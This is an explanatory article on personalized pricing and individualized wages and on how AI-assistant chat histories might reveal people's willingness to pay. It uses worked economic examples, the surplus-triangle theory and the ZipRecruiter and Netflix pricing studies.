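# Chat histories with AI assistants and individualized prices and wages

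## What are individualized prices and wages, and what does a chat history add?

An individualized price is a price that a seller sets for one person using data about that person. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which is responsible for consumer protection and competition, calls this practice personalized pricing and defines it as using personal data to set prices according to what a company believes an individual is willing to spend. Critics call it surveillance pricing. Both names refer to the same practice, as Novak explains in *What’s the Difference Between Surveillance Pricing and Dynamic Pricing?* (2026), and people who want a neutral term tend to use "personalized pricing". An individualized wage is pay that an employer sets for one worker using data about that worker, and not only about the job.

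Individualized prices and wages both depend on information about the worst terms a person would accept, which people have good reason to keep private. AI assistants such as ChatGPT now hold long records of what people say about their plans, money and work. A firm that could read such a record might find those terms, or something close to them, in the person's own words. So far, there is no direct public evidence that any firm sets prices or pay from chat histories. The worry is an inference from economic theory and from what firms already do with other personal data.

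### The gain from a trade

A buyer's willingness to pay is the highest price they would pay for something. Someone who would pay up to $100 for headphones and gets them for $60 is $40 better off, which economists call the buyer's surplus. A worker's reservation wage is the lowest pay they would accept for the work, and the worker's surplus is the wage minus that amount. A courier who would do a shift for as little as $90 and earns $130 has a surplus of $40.

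The courier firm also has a limit, which is the most it would pay for the shift. If that is $160, any wage between the courier's minimum of $90 and $160 leaves both better off than no deal. A firm that doesn't know the courier's minimum has to offer enough to be fairly sure the courier will accept, so the courier can earn more than the $91 the firm could offer if it knew.

Both limits depend on the outside option, which is the best alternative a person has if they refuse. A shopper with a rival quote of $70 will not pay $100 for the same headphones, however much they want them. A courier with rent due on Friday and no other work may accept a shift they would have turned down a month earlier. A firm can therefore infer a good deal about someone's limit by learning what alternatives they have.

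A small example shows what the number itself could be worth. A seller with no competitors has a good that costs nothing to make, and five buyers want one unit each. They value it at $20, $40, $60, $80 and $100, so trade can create at most $300 of value.

| Price | Buyers | Profit | Buyers' surplus | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 for all | 5 | $100 | $200 | $0 |
| $40 for all | 4 | $160 | $120 | $20 |
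| $60 for all | 3 | $180 | $60 | $60 |
| $80 for all | 2 | $160 | $20 | $120 |
| $100 for all | 1 | $100 | $0 | $200 |
| Each buyer's own valuation | 5 | $300 | $0 | $0 |

If the seller cannot tell the buyers apart, the most profitable single price is $60. Profit is $180, and the two buyers willing to pay the most share a surplus of $60. Another $60 of value is lost because the buyers willing to pay only $20 and $40 go without a good that would have cost nothing to supply.

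Now suppose the seller knows all five valuations and charges each buyer exactly that amount. (Buyers are indifferent at that price but are usually assumed to buy, and a one-cent discount would give them a reason to.) Everyone buys, and profit rises to $300. The $80 and $100 buyers pay $20 and $40 more than before. The two who previously went without now have the good, but they pay exactly what it is worth to them. No buyer is better off than before, and the seller gets both the surplus that buyers used to keep and the value that was lost when two of them didn't buy.

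Osborne, in *The theory of the firm and industry equilibrium*, shows that in general, when each buyer wants one unit, the informed monopolist sells to everyone who values the good at more than it costs to supply. This is efficient, but the monopolist keeps all the surplus, which Osborne thinks unlikely to be equitable "unless the monopolist is needy". The zero in the last row is a limiting case. The FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) accepts the theory for a monopolist with perfect knowledge, but adds that real sellers would misjudge people and would usually face competitors.

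### Three degrees of price discrimination

Economists still classify these practices using a scheme from Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). In first-degree price discrimination, the seller charges each buyer the most they are willing to pay, as in the last row of the table. In third-degree price discrimination, the seller groups buyers by a trait it can observe and charges each group a different price. Varian's survey *Price Discrimination* (1987) gives student discounts as an example.

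The meaning of second-degree price discrimination has changed since 1920. Pigou meant a rougher version of the first degree, with a few price steps instead of a separate price for every valuation. Modern economists mean a price schedule that is the same for everybody but charges a different amount per unit depending on how much a person buys, as with a bulk discount. The numbering confuses students, and a lecturer in an MIT OpenCourseWare recording suggests telling the degrees apart by how much the seller knows about the buyer, which is everything in the first degree, something in the third, and nothing in the second.

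Pigou believed that only third-degree price discrimination occurred in practice. Bargaining separately with every customer, he argued, "would involve enormous cost and trouble", invite mistakes, and expose the seller's agents to bribery. He also doubted that the state could leave sellers free to do it, even if they were willing. Almost seventy years later, Varian gave two more reasons why take-it-or-leave-it offers are rare. Sellers usually cannot credibly threaten to walk away from a customer who says no, and they usually do not know enough about what the customer wants. He saw traces of attempts to price this way in the goods that people still haggled over, from aircraft to refrigerators.

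Software removes most of these obstacles. A website can quote each visitor a different price at almost no cost, there is no sales agent to bribe, and buyers can't haggle. But the seller still lacks knowledge of the individual, so in practice an individualized price is third-degree price discrimination with groups of one. Pigou saw that third-degree discrimination approaches first-degree as the number of groups grows, but the two become the same only if the seller correctly estimates the most each person would pay. How accurate such estimates are is an empirical question.

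### Dynamic prices, group discounts and coupons

Under dynamic pricing, a price changes with time, demand or stock, regardless of who is buying, so everyone who looks at the same moment sees the same price. Novak's example is a bottle of cold water that costs more in hot weather. Ride fares are harder to classify. The FTC notes that they can differ between adjoining neighbourhoods because local supply and demand differ. That is still dynamic pricing. But an app could also raise fares for everyone when a concert ends and add a little more for one particular rider, who could not tell from the fare shown how much of the increase was individual.

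A group discount depends only on whether the buyer belongs to the group. Every student pays the student price, and anyone can read the rule. Insurance and credit prices depend on the individual customer, but a risky customer also costs more to serve. The economist George Stigler's definition, which Varian prefers, accounts for such differences in cost. It says that discrimination exists when similar goods sell at prices in different ratios to marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. By that test, a premium that varies only with risk is no more discriminatory than a delivery charge that varies with distance.

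Sellers can also use coupons to charge individualized prices, even though a coupon looks like the opposite of a surcharge. Suppose the seller in the example posts a list price of $100 and sends four of the five buyers private coupons worth $20, $40, $60 and $80. Those four pay $80, $60, $40 and $20, and the fifth pays the list price. The four with coupons think they got a deal, but all five buyers pay exactly what they would have paid under perfect individual prices.

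A 2018 note from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, calls the two strategies equivalent because people end up paying a personal net price either way. It adds that shoppers find discounts harder to compare and so are less likely to object. Amazon customers did object in 2000, after one of them deleted his browser's cookies and then saw a lower price for the same DVD. Jeff Bezos responded by promising that the company would never test prices based on customer demographics.

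Whether a personal discount helps anyone depends on the list price. If the seller had kept it at $60 and sent coupons only to the two buyers who would otherwise go without, nobody would have paid more than before, and profit would still have risen from $180 to $240. But raising the list price to $100 before sending coupons brings in $300, and a buyer with a coupon cannot tell whether the seller has done this. The FTC describes a shopper who thinks a price is a reward for past purchases when it is really a higher price based on information about disposable income. Paul Singer, a lawyer who worked on consumer protection in the Texas attorney general's office for over 20 years, told Novak that grocery loyalty programmes use personal data to give people lower prices. That is a fair defence of a programme if its list prices would have been the same without it, but an outsider would find this difficult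 to check.

### What the practice requires

Knowing what people would pay is not enough for a seller to charge them that much. Varian lists three conditions: some market power, a way to sort buyers, and a way to stop them from reselling to one another.

A seller has market power if it can charge more than marginal cost without losing all its customers, so it need not be a monopoly. If a rival offered the five buyers the same good at $30, the seller could not sustain a personal price above $30, whatever it knew about them. But rivals protect only the people who would turn to them. In one of the FTC's hypothetical cases, a ride company charges a user more because data show no competitor's app on the user's phone. The company has more power over that rider than over one who checks two apps, and it needs personal data to tell them apart. The matching condition for wages is monopsony power, an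 employer's ability to pay less than the value of the work without losing all its workers.

Charging people different prices works only if the groups are based on a trait that people cannot easily change. Pigou imagined a railway that charged one fare to passengers carrying pencils and another to passengers without them. Passengers would immediately start carrying pencils or leave them behind, whichever got them the lower fare, and the railway would gain nothing. Wealth works much better as a basis for setting prices, because a rich patient would not become poor to get a lower doctor's fee.

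The scheme in the example fails if the $20 buyer can order five units and resell four of them, as Osborne points out. Sellers can forbid resale by contract or sell a cut-down version at the lower price, and some things are hard to resell anyway, such as medical treatment or a plane ticket in the buyer's name. Labour is mostly hard to resell too. For example, a courier on a low rate cannot easily get paid for a shift through a colleague on a higher one.

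### What an assistant keeps

A chat history matters mainly for the second of the three conditions. The term covers the stored transcripts of a person's conversations with an assistant, and any profile or memory that the system makes from them. Memory consists of short notes about the user that carry over into later conversations. Some assistants also let users connect an email account or a calendar, which can give the assistant access to bookings, bills and appointments, though access to a mailbox doesn't mean that a copy of it is stored.

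Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined the memory part of chat histories. Eighty regular ChatGPT users, most of them in Europe and the United States, requested their own data and donated it. The data included 2,050 memory entries, 96 per cent of which ChatGPT had saved without a detectable instruction such as "remember". A language model labelled 28 per cent of the entries as containing personal data in the legal sense and 52 per cent as containing psychological information, most often a preference, wish or goal. The model agreed with human annotators 93 per cent of the time on the psychological categories but only 74 per cent on the legal ones, so the 28 per cent figure is rough. The participants are also not typical users, since each had at least a hundred conversations with ChatGPT.

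Some of the entries directly concern users' outside options. One records that a user relies heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of limited access to doctors and "financial constraints", which a company selling online consultations could use when setting a price. Another notes that a user is preparing for an interview for a particular job, which the interviewing employer could use when deciding what wage to offer.

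Transcripts contain much more than the memories an assistant saves from them. Even in conversations that produced a memory, only about one exchange in eleven led to one, and the memories omit details a seller would want. One participant asked for "cheap meal suggestions" that would give more energy through the day. The resulting memory, as Dash and colleagues quote it, mentions energy levels and diet but leaves out the word "cheap".

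*What LLMs Know About Their Users* (Schneier, 2025) gives an example of a fuller profile. It reproduces parts of a summary that the software developer Simon Willison got ChatGPT to print about himself. The summary placed him in Half Moon Bay, California, and described him as a keen birdwatcher who is fond of pelicans, cooks and experiments with cocktails. It listed his phone's operating system and model code, his paid subscription, the age of his account and how many days he had been active that month. It also recorded that he tends to cross-check information, including price comparisons, and that he had looked into cutting cloud storage costs across three named providers. A seller might well conclude from those last two items that he would notice an inflated quote. However, the quoted parts don't include a budget, a deadline or how much he would pay for anything, and Willison remarked that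 he used a different assistant more.

Shops, advertisers and data brokers (firms that collect and sell personal data) already hold clicks, locations and purchase records. These show what a person did, but the firm has to guess why. Dash and colleagues similarly distinguish advertising-funded platforms, which collect behavioural data to place users in broad audience segments, from assistants, which need to know a person's goals and intentions to be of much use over time.

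The FTC's hypothetical cases include a hotel that charges a guest more because data suggest a trip to a funeral. The hotel would have to infer that from browsing and location records. In a conversation with an AI assistant, the guest might give the reason for the trip, the deadline, the budget and the lack of an alternative in one sentence, such as "The funeral is on Thursday, I can spend $400, and the only other hotel in town is full."

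Such a sentence may not be true. People presumably describe their situation frankly to an assistant because they get better help that way and do not expect a seller to read it. If they did expect that, they could easily state a different budget.

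## What do buyers lose when a seller learns what each would pay?

A monopolist that knows exactly what each of the five buyers in the earlier example would pay leaves them with no surplus. But a chat history would rarely give a seller such exact knowledge, and partial knowledge can leave buyers with less surplus than before or more. The result depends on how the information divides buyers into groups and on how rival sellers and buyers respond.

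### The surplus triangle

In *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015) considered every way that information could split a monopolist's buyers into segments, where everyone in a segment faces the same price and the seller chooses the most profitable price for each segment. They proved that the outcome has only three limits. Buyers' surplus cannot be below zero, profit cannot be below what the best single price for the whole market would earn, and the two together cannot exceed the total value that trade can create.

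*The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown* (Tekdir, 2026) gives a short proof of these limits. Buyers refuse any price above what the good is worth to them, so they never end up worse off than if they had not bought. The seller can always ignore the information and earn the old profit by charging the old single price in every segment. And no set of prices can create value that was not there. The surprising part of the theorem is that any division of surplus within these limits can be achieved by sorting the buyers in some way.

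On a graph of buyers' surplus against profit, the possible outcomes form a triangle. For the five-buyer market, its corners are (0, 300), (0, 180) and (120, 180), with buyers' surplus first. Perfect individual prices lead to (0, 300). At (0, 180), the buyers have nothing and the seller earns no more than it did without the information, so the information has only destroyed value. At (120, 180), the buyers keep the $60 they had under the single price and also get the $60 that the single price wasted.

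Reaching that last corner means treating buyers with the same valuation differently, so it is easier to show with 75 buyers, fifteen at each valuation. In a 2013 working version of their paper, Bergemann and colleagues describe a method that would sort them like this:

| Segment | $20 buyers | $40 buyers | $60 buyers | $80 buyers | $100 buyers | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | $20 | $540 |
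| B | 0 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 8 | $40 | $1,440 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | $60 | $720 |

In segment A, the seller earns $540 whether it sells to all 27 people at $20 or to nine of them at $60. In segment B, prices of $40 and $60 are equally profitable. If the seller picks the lower price when two are equally profitable, everyone buys and nobody pays more than $60. Total profit is $2,700, the same as a single price of $60 would have earned from these people, but buyers' surplus doubles from $900 to $1,800.

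*A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'* (2026) gives counterexamples to a secondary claim in the original paper, that a seller charging random prices within segments could always be replaced by one charging a fixed price in each. The counterexamples do not affect the triangle result.

Regulators would need to know the demand curve to use the triangle, and they rarely do. Tekdir therefore works out what is possible when they know only the most that any buyer would pay. If that is $100, buyers' surplus cannot average more than about $37 per person, whatever the demand curve and however the seller's information divides buyers into groups. In one market, buyers reach that limit when the seller charges everyone the same price and uses no personal data.

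### How rough information can help

Suppose five buyers value a good at $20, five others value it at $60, and it costs nothing to supply. The seller would earn $200 by charging $20 and selling to all ten, but $300 by charging $60 and selling to only five. The seller therefore charges $60, which leaves the five who buy with no surplus and the other five without the good.

Now the seller learns which phone each buyer has. All five of the $20 buyers have an old phone, and so do two of the $60 buyers. The seller would earn $140 from these seven people by charging $20, but only $120 by charging $60, so it gives everyone with an old phone the lower price. It still charges $60 to the other three buyers.

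| What the seller knows | Profit | Buyers' surplus | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individuals | $300 | $0 | $100 |
| Who has an old phone | $320 | $80 | $0 |
| Every valuation | $400 | $0 | $0 |

The two $60 buyers with old phones gain $40 each, and nobody pays more than before. This happens because the information is good enough to make the seller want the $20 buyers' business, but too rough to identify the two people in the group who would pay more. If the seller could identify them, it would take the whole $400.

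Adding a third $60 buyer to the discount group would end the discount, because a price of $60 would then earn $180 there and a price of $20 only $160. The discount would also end if the good cost more than $4 to supply, because that cost takes a larger share of a low price than of a high one. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) find in *The Limits of Price Discrimination with a Bayesian Seller* that the corner that is best for buyers can be unattainable when whoever sorts the buyers does not know the seller's costs.

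Someone also has to want to keep the information rough. As Bergemann and colleagues point out, an internet company that sells data to sellers for use in pricing has an incentive to sell as much of it as possible. A company that wanted to help consumers could release just enough to bring prices down, but it would have to let some buyers pay less than others with the same valuation. In the example, two of the $60 buyers pay $20 and three pay $60. All five would therefore have a reason to misstate their valuation, even to a company trying to help them.

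### Which case does a chat history resemble?

A phone model is a rough signal of what its owner would pay, because people with very different budgets own the same phone. A conversation that reveals a buyer's budget, deadline and alternatives would let a seller tell those people apart. In these models, a monopolist never earns less by knowing more, so one that could get the full conversation would have no reason to use only a summary. If nothing else keeps the information rough, chat data probably resemble the last row of the table more than the middle one. This is an inference from theory, since nobody has observed a seller using such data.

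Even a long chat history would leave some doubt about what a person would pay. *Good Data and Bad Data* (Farboodi, Haghpanah and Shourideh, 2025) models a seller that can learn what type of customer someone is, but never their exact valuation. In this model, two conditions together are enough to ensure that every improvement in the seller's information makes buyers worse off, whatever the seller already knew. The first is that the types' demand curves are shifted or stretched versions of a single curve whose valuations follow a log-concave distribution, such as a bell curve or an even spread. The second is that the demand curves are not too far apart.

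Suppose an online course costs nothing to provide to one more person. The most that each of 200 students would pay is spread evenly between $0 and $60, and for 200 professionals it is spread evenly between $0 and $100. The most profitable single price is $37.50, at which 75 students and 125 professionals enrol. If the seller learns who is a professional, it charges students $30 and professionals $50, and 100 of each enrol.

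| | Single price | Price for each group |
|---|---|---|
| People enrolled | 200 | 200 |
| Profit | $7,500 | $8,000 |
| Buyers' surplus | $4,750 | $4,000 |

The students gain about $656 in total and the professionals lose about $1,406, so buyers as a group lose $750. The seller gains $500 of that. The other $250 benefits nobody, because 25 places go to students who value the course at between $30 and $37.50 instead of to 25 professionals who value it at between $37.50 and $50. Pigou found this pattern for straight-line demand curves a century ago.

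In the ten-buyer market, the single price excluded everybody with a low valuation, so even a rough hint about what buyers would pay could bring in new customers. Here the seller was already serving both groups, and learning more about them mainly helps it charge the professionals more. Chat data would therefore be most likely to hurt buyers in markets where an ordinary price already attracts customers of every type. Sales records could sometimes show whether customers gained or lost, and *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* (2026) sets out when a monopolist's prices and quantities in two periods are enough to do so.

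Keeping each person's own data from the seller may not be enough to protect buyers. Kuwahara and Mikami (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Disclosure and Welfare*, require that whatever a platform publishes reveal nothing about any single buyer's valuation, and find that the whole triangle is still attainable. For example, suppose there are two buyers, each equally likely to have a high or a low valuation, and the platform announces only whether their valuations match. The seller learns nothing about either buyer's valuation from the announcement alone, but can ask one buyer for their valuation and use the answer to set the other's price. The buyer who answers has no reason to lie, because the answer does not affect their own price.

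### When rivals also set individual prices

When there is a second seller, individual prices can have the opposite effect. Thisse and Vives's *On the Strategic Choice of Spatial Price Policy* (1988) studies two firms that can either charge everyone the same price or charge each customer according to location. Rhodes and Zhou's *Personalized Pricing and Competition* (2024) uses a version of this model as a benchmark.

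In a simple example, two shops, A and B, stand at opposite ends of a street, with 100 customers spread evenly between them. Stock costs the shops nothing, and each customer would pay $10 to avoid walking the full length of the street. Distance can also represent taste, in which case a customer who lives next to shop A strongly prefers its brand.

If each shop has to charge everyone the same price, both charge $10 and each earns $500. If both know where every customer lives, they compete for each one separately. Someone a quarter of the way from shop A to shop B would have to walk half the street further to reach B, and so prefers A by $5. B would cut its price to almost nothing to win that customer, so A has to lower its price to $5 to keep the sale. People at the ends of the street still pay $10, and those in the middle pay almost nothing. The average price falls to $5, no one pays more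 than before, and each shop's profit falls to $250.

Both shops would be better off if neither used the data, but a shop that abstained alone would lose out to the other. If B kept charging everyone $10, A could charge nearby customers more and distant ones less, sell to the whole street and earn $1,000. Thisse and Vives found that discriminating by location is the only equilibrium, even though both firms may earn more with uniform prices.

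The finding that nobody pays more depends on customers being spread evenly. If most of them live near the middle, competition for them pushes the single price below $10. The individual prices stay the same because each depends only on where the customer lives, so people at the ends of the street pay more than they would under a single price. Rhodes and Zhou find the same pattern in a much more general model. Customers who see two products as close substitutes gain from individual prices, while customers with a strong favourite lose. Buyers as a group still gain if everyone would have bought something at the single prices and the distribution of tastes meets a technical condition.

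When many people would not have bought, the result can reverse. If products are expensive to make, for example, some customers will value only one of them at more than it costs to make. The firm that makes it then has a monopoly over those customers and can charge each of them the most they would pay. Higher costs also hurt buyers more under individual prices, because rivals pass on a cost increase in full, whereas firms charging single prices absorb part of it. In Rhodes and Zhou's simulations, buyers as a group gain from individual prices when costs are below a certain level and lose when they are above it.

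The effect on buyers also depends on who has the data, and chat histories are more likely to reach a few large companies than every shop. Suppose that only shop B knows where customers live, and that A must post its price first. A's best price is $5, B wins three quarters of the street, and a customer living at B's door pays $15. Nobody pays that much when both shops have the data or when neither does. Customers as a group still do better here than if each shop charged everyone the same price, but Rhodes and Zhou show that in other markets customers can be worse off than if all the firms, or none of them, could set individual prices.

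To set prices in this way, a seller needs to know how much a customer prefers it to a rival, not just how much the customer can afford. When people ask an AI assistant to compare two products, they often explain which one they are leaning towards. A record of that conversation would show roughly how strongly they prefer one to the other.

### Buyers who hide

The discussion so far has assumed that buyers do nothing to protect themselves. *Conditioning Prices on Purchase History* (Acquisti and Varian, 2001) considers a shop that remembers what people paid before, and customers who can delete their cookies or pay anonymously.

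Suppose the ten buyers from the phone example visit the shop twice and want the good each time. A constant price of $60 earns $600 over the two visits. If the buyers don't think ahead to the second visit, the shop can earn $700 instead. It charges everyone $60 on the first visit and records who pays. On the second visit, it charges those five buyers $60 again and offers the good for $20 to the five who refused.

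Suppose one of the $60 buyers works this out, refuses to buy on the first visit, and pays $20 on the second. Profit drops back to $600. If two of them do it, profit is $500, and the shop would have been better off not keeping records.

A cleverer scheme would not help the shop. Someone who values the good at $60 can gain $40 by waiting for the $20 offer, so the shop has to leave them at least that much surplus to get them to buy twice. It can therefore charge them at most $80 for both purchases. If five such buyers pay $80 each and five others pay $20 once, the shop earns $500. Acquisti and Varian prove that such a scheme never beats the best constant price if all the buyers look ahead and can hide, whatever the two valuations are and however many buyers have each.

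They also explain why real shops keep records anyway. Some customers don't look ahead, or find hiding too much trouble. Others accept being recognised because they get something for it, such as one-click ordering or good recommendations. In that case, individual pricing is profitable only if the extra service is worth more to customers who value the product highly.

An assistant's memory looks like a service of this kind. A person who wipes it to protect their privacy has to explain their situation all over again, which is much harder than deleting a cookie. Wiping it may not be enough either. According to *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), a shopping agent that faithfully acts on its user's preferences can reveal what the user is willing to pay through how it shops, even without any stored history.

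Buyers are safest when they can choose which segment they are in. For example, the game shop Steam sets prices by region, and some customers use software to appear to be in a poorer country. *Strategy-proof Market Segmentation against Price Discrimination* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens if everyone can switch segments freely and the seller then sets one price for each segment.

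Suppose a market has 500 buyers who would pay $20 and 500 who would pay $60, and all the $20 buyers are in a discount segment. The $60 buyers will join that segment until it contains 250 of them. The seller then earns $15,000 there from either price, and one more arrival would push the price up to $60. The seller's total profit is $30,000, the same as with no data, and buyers gain $10,000 because 250 of them pay $20 instead of $60. Kuang and colleagues prove that free switching always holds profit to the single-price level and leaves no buyer worse off. A chat history does not fit this model well, because people cannot easily swap their own past conversations for someone else's.

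### Buyers who choose what to reveal

People could also show sellers their data when it would get them a better price. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2019) analyses this for data that the seller can verify. In its main example, a monopolist faces a buyer whose valuation is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100 (0 to 1 in the paper). Without disclosure, the monopolist charges $50.

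Suppose first that buyers can reveal either everything or nothing, as with a single "allow tracking" button. A buyer who reveals their valuation pays that full amount, so anyone who values the good at more than the price charged to silent buyers stays silent. The seller knows this and never charges silent buyers less than $50, so no buyer does better than if individual prices were impossible.

Buyers may do much worse. If the seller assumes that anyone who stays silent would pay $100, it charges them $100, so buyers gain nothing by staying silent. In that equilibrium, everybody reveals their valuation and the seller takes the whole surplus. The right to refuse tracking is then worthless, because the seller treats refusal as a sign that the buyer would pay $100.

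Buyers do better if they can prove that their valuation lies in a range. Suppose some prove that they value the product at between $50 and $100, others at between $25 and $50, and so on down. In each range the seller's best price is the lowest valuation, because a higher price would lose too many sales. Everyone buys, and nobody pays more than $50. Average surplus per buyer rises from $12.50 to $16.67, and average profit per buyer rises from $25 to $33.33.

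This works only if buyers can prove their range. A buyer who would pay $80 must not be able to claim to be in the $25 to $50 range, so a budget typed into a chat would not be enough. Ali and colleagues suggest that an intermediary could verify the range without passing on anything else.

When sellers compete, the single button is enough, as long as buyers can press it for some sellers and not others. On the street with two shops, people in the quarter nearest shop A can hide their location from A and reveal it to B. B offers them its lowest possible price to try to win them over. A knows only that they live somewhere in its quarter, so the best it can do is charge them $5. People in the middle half of the street reveal their location to both shops and pay $5 or less. Everybody therefore pays at most $5, half the single price of $10, including people at the ends of the street, who would pay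 the full $10 if both shops knew where they lived. The strategy fails if the nearer shop can learn the buyer's location from someone else.

### What the harm depends on

To leave buyers with no surplus, a seller needs market power over them, but not always accurate knowledge of their valuations. At the (0, 180) corner of the triangle, rough information eliminates buyers' surplus, although the seller earns no more than before. To take all the value that trade can create, the seller needs accurate knowledge. A seller's mistakes can either help or hurt an individual buyer. Suppose a seller knows that someone would pay either $80 or $100, with equal odds. Charging $80 guarantees a sale, while charging $100 earns $50 on average, so the seller charges $80 and a buyer who would have paid $100 keeps $20. But if the two possibilities are $20 and $100, the seller earns more on average by charging $100,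 and a buyer who would have paid $20 doesn't buy.

A shopping agent can make a seller's mistakes more expensive. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models pricing software and a shopping agent that separately estimate what a product is worth to the buyer. Suppose both follow a rule that the buyer should keep 20 per cent of that value. If the software estimates the value at $100, it sets a price of $80. If the agent estimates it at $90, it will pay no more than $72, so there is no sale even though both use the same rule for what is fair. The agent may also ask for evidence of how the seller set its price, or be slower to accept that seller's offers in future. Xie concludes that better information does not always make the seller more money.

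A traveller who needs to fly tomorrow on a route with one airline will gain little from an agent that refuses high fares. A single price gives such travellers some protection, because the airline has to set it with less desperate customers in mind. If the airline could tell from a chat history who had no alternative, it could raise the fare only for them and keep competing for everyone else. The people with the fewest options might then pay much more, even if the average fare stayed the same or fell.

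## How common is individualized pricing, and how much does it earn?

Few companies have let researchers measure what individual prices earn, and there is no reliable public count of how many companies use them. The best measurement comes from ZipRecruiter, a website where employers pay a monthly fee to find job candidates. Dubé and Misra ran two pricing experiments with the company in 2015 (*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, 2022). They studied small businesses, typically with fewer than 50 employees and one to three jobs to fill.

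### The ZipRecruiter experiments

New ZipRecruiter customers answered questions about their business and the job they wanted to advertise before they saw a price. In the first experiment, the site showed 7,867 of them a monthly price picked at random from ten options between $19 and $399. At the usual price of $99, 24 per cent subscribed. At $399, 11 per cent did, but revenue per prospective customer was nearly twice as high. An extra customer costs ZipRecruiter almost nothing to serve, so nearly all of the increase was profit.

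Random prices also show which customers a high price puts off. Suppose 20 per cent of restaurants and 20 per cent of law firms subscribe at $200, but only 10 per cent of restaurants and 15 per cent of law firms do at $300. Raising the price from $200 to $300 would cut revenue per restaurant from $40 to $30 but increase revenue per law firm from $40 to $45, so the site would earn more by charging them different prices. Dubé and Misra made this kind of comparison for twelve of the registration questions at once and calculated the most profitable price for each customer, as well as the best single price, which was $327. The table shows their estimates, with revenue and surplus per prospective customer.

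| Pricing | Monthly price | Share who subscribe | Revenue | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single price | $327 | 12% | $39.01 | $95.22 |
| Individual prices | $126 to $6,292 | 12% | $46.57 | $71.41 |
| Individual prices with a cap | $126 to $499 | 13% | $42.21 | $93.28 |

Without a cap, individual prices would have earned the company 19 per cent more than the best single price and reduced buyers' surplus by 25 per cent. In dollars, customers would have lost about three times as much as the company gained. Still, 63 per cent of them would have paid less than $327. Total surplus would have fallen because a minority would have paid far more, in some cases thousands of dollars a month.

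Those very high prices are the least certain part of the estimate. Nobody in the experiment had seen a price above $399, so Dubé and Misra had to extrapolate. Capping prices at $499 shrinks the loss of surplus from 25 per cent to 2 per cent, so almost all of the estimated harm came from prices above $499. The cap also reduces the profit gain to 8 per cent.

The second experiment tested the predictions on 5,315 new small-business customers. About a quarter saw a price of $99, another quarter saw $249, and the rest saw an individual price capped at $499. Average revenue per prospective customer was $22.57 at $99, $37.79 at $249, and $41.59 with individual prices. Individual prices earned 10 per cent more than $249, although the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.069). ZipRecruiter tested $249 instead of $327 partly because its managers thought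 customers would find it more acceptable. As a result, no field experiment has tested the 19 per cent gain over the best single price.

The effect on customers looks worse when individual prices are compared with those ZipRecruiter actually charged. No individual price was below the original $99. Soon after the first experiment, ZipRecruiter raised its standard price to $249. Compared with that price, capped individual prices reduced buyers' surplus by 11 per cent. Dubé and Misra prefer $327 as the benchmark because they would expect a mature company to find its most profitable single price, but ZipRecruiter was still charging $249 in May 2021.

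Most of the extra revenue would have come from learning that $99 was too low. The best single price would have raised revenue by 55 per cent, and individual prices would have added 19 per cent to that. A company that has never tested its prices may therefore gain more from a simple experiment than from personal data.

### More detail does not always cost buyers more

Dubé and Misra also asked what would happen if a privacy law let the company use only some of the answers. They sorted the questions into six groups, covering the employer's state, the job category, the benefits on offer, full-time or part-time work, the type of company, and the number of openings. They calculated prices and surplus for 62 combinations of these groups.

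Every combination left buyers with less surplus than the best single price. They kept between about 70 and 87 per cent of the surplus they had under that price, depending on the combination. Their surplus tended to fall as the company used more groups, but not always. Buyers lost almost $1 more per head when the company could use only the benefits question than when it could also use company type and number of openings. Adding the state or the job category did make buyers worse off.

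This fits the theory of Bergemann and colleagues, in which the effect of information depends on how it sorts buyers as well as how much of it there is. A law that bans some kinds of data could therefore leave buyers worse off. At ZipRecruiter, though, a ban on using any of the answers would have left buyers with the most surplus if the company then charged $327 or less.

The total also doesn't show which businesses gained. Those that would have paid less than $327 tended to be small and hiring part-time staff, while those offering generous benefits tended to be ones that would have paid more. Dubé and Misra point out that someone who cares most about the buyers with the least surplus might therefore prefer individual prices, even though the total falls.

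Even with all six groups, individualized prices earned only 30 per cent of what ZipRecruiter could have earned by knowing exactly what each customer would pay. Employers' answers didn't include anything about their budget or how urgently they needed to hire. The answers were probably honest, because the site also used them to match employers with candidates, and an employer who lied would get worse matches.

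### Browsing history and the price of Netflix

Demographics can be much less useful to a seller than the answers businesses gave ZipRecruiter. Shiller (2020) estimated that Netflix could have raised its profits by only 0.25 per cent by basing individual prices on demographics. With web-browsing histories, the gain would have been 12.99 per cent. Both figures come from simulations, and Netflix never charged these prices.

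An earlier version of the study, Shiller (2016), *Personalized Price Discrimination Using Big Data*, describes the method. The data covered 61,312 computer users in 2006, when Netflix rented out DVDs by post. They included demographics such as each user's income range, age range and household size, and how often the user visited each of 4,788 websites. Shiller inferred who subscribed to Netflix mainly from how many of its pages they opened per visit.

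Netflix charged everyone the same prices, so Shiller could not observe how people reacted to different ones. He predicted how likely each person was to subscribe at the existing prices, then estimated how sensitive customers were to price by assuming that Netflix had already chosen its prices to maximise profit. This assumption is standard in economics, but ZipRecruiter was charging less than a third of its most profitable single price when Dubé and Misra began studying it. If Netflix had made a similar mistake, the simulated gains could be quite inaccurate.

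Browsing history is also hard for customers to manipulate. In Acquisti and Varian's model, buyers protect themselves by hiding a past purchase, so they must know that the purchase affects their price. Shiller found that Netflix should charge more to people who visited Amazon or Wikipedia. Few customers would guess this, and those who did would be unlikely to stop using Wikipedia to get a cheaper DVD subscription.

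### What pricing consultants sell

Companies can hire other firms to help them set individual prices. In July 2024, the FTC ordered eight firms that sell pricing tools or advice to explain what they offered. They were Mastercard, JPMorgan Chase, Accenture, McKinsey, Revionics, Bloomreach, PROS and Task Software (Fortune, 2024). In January 2025, FTC staff published initial findings based on documents from all of them except JPMorgan Chase and Task Software.

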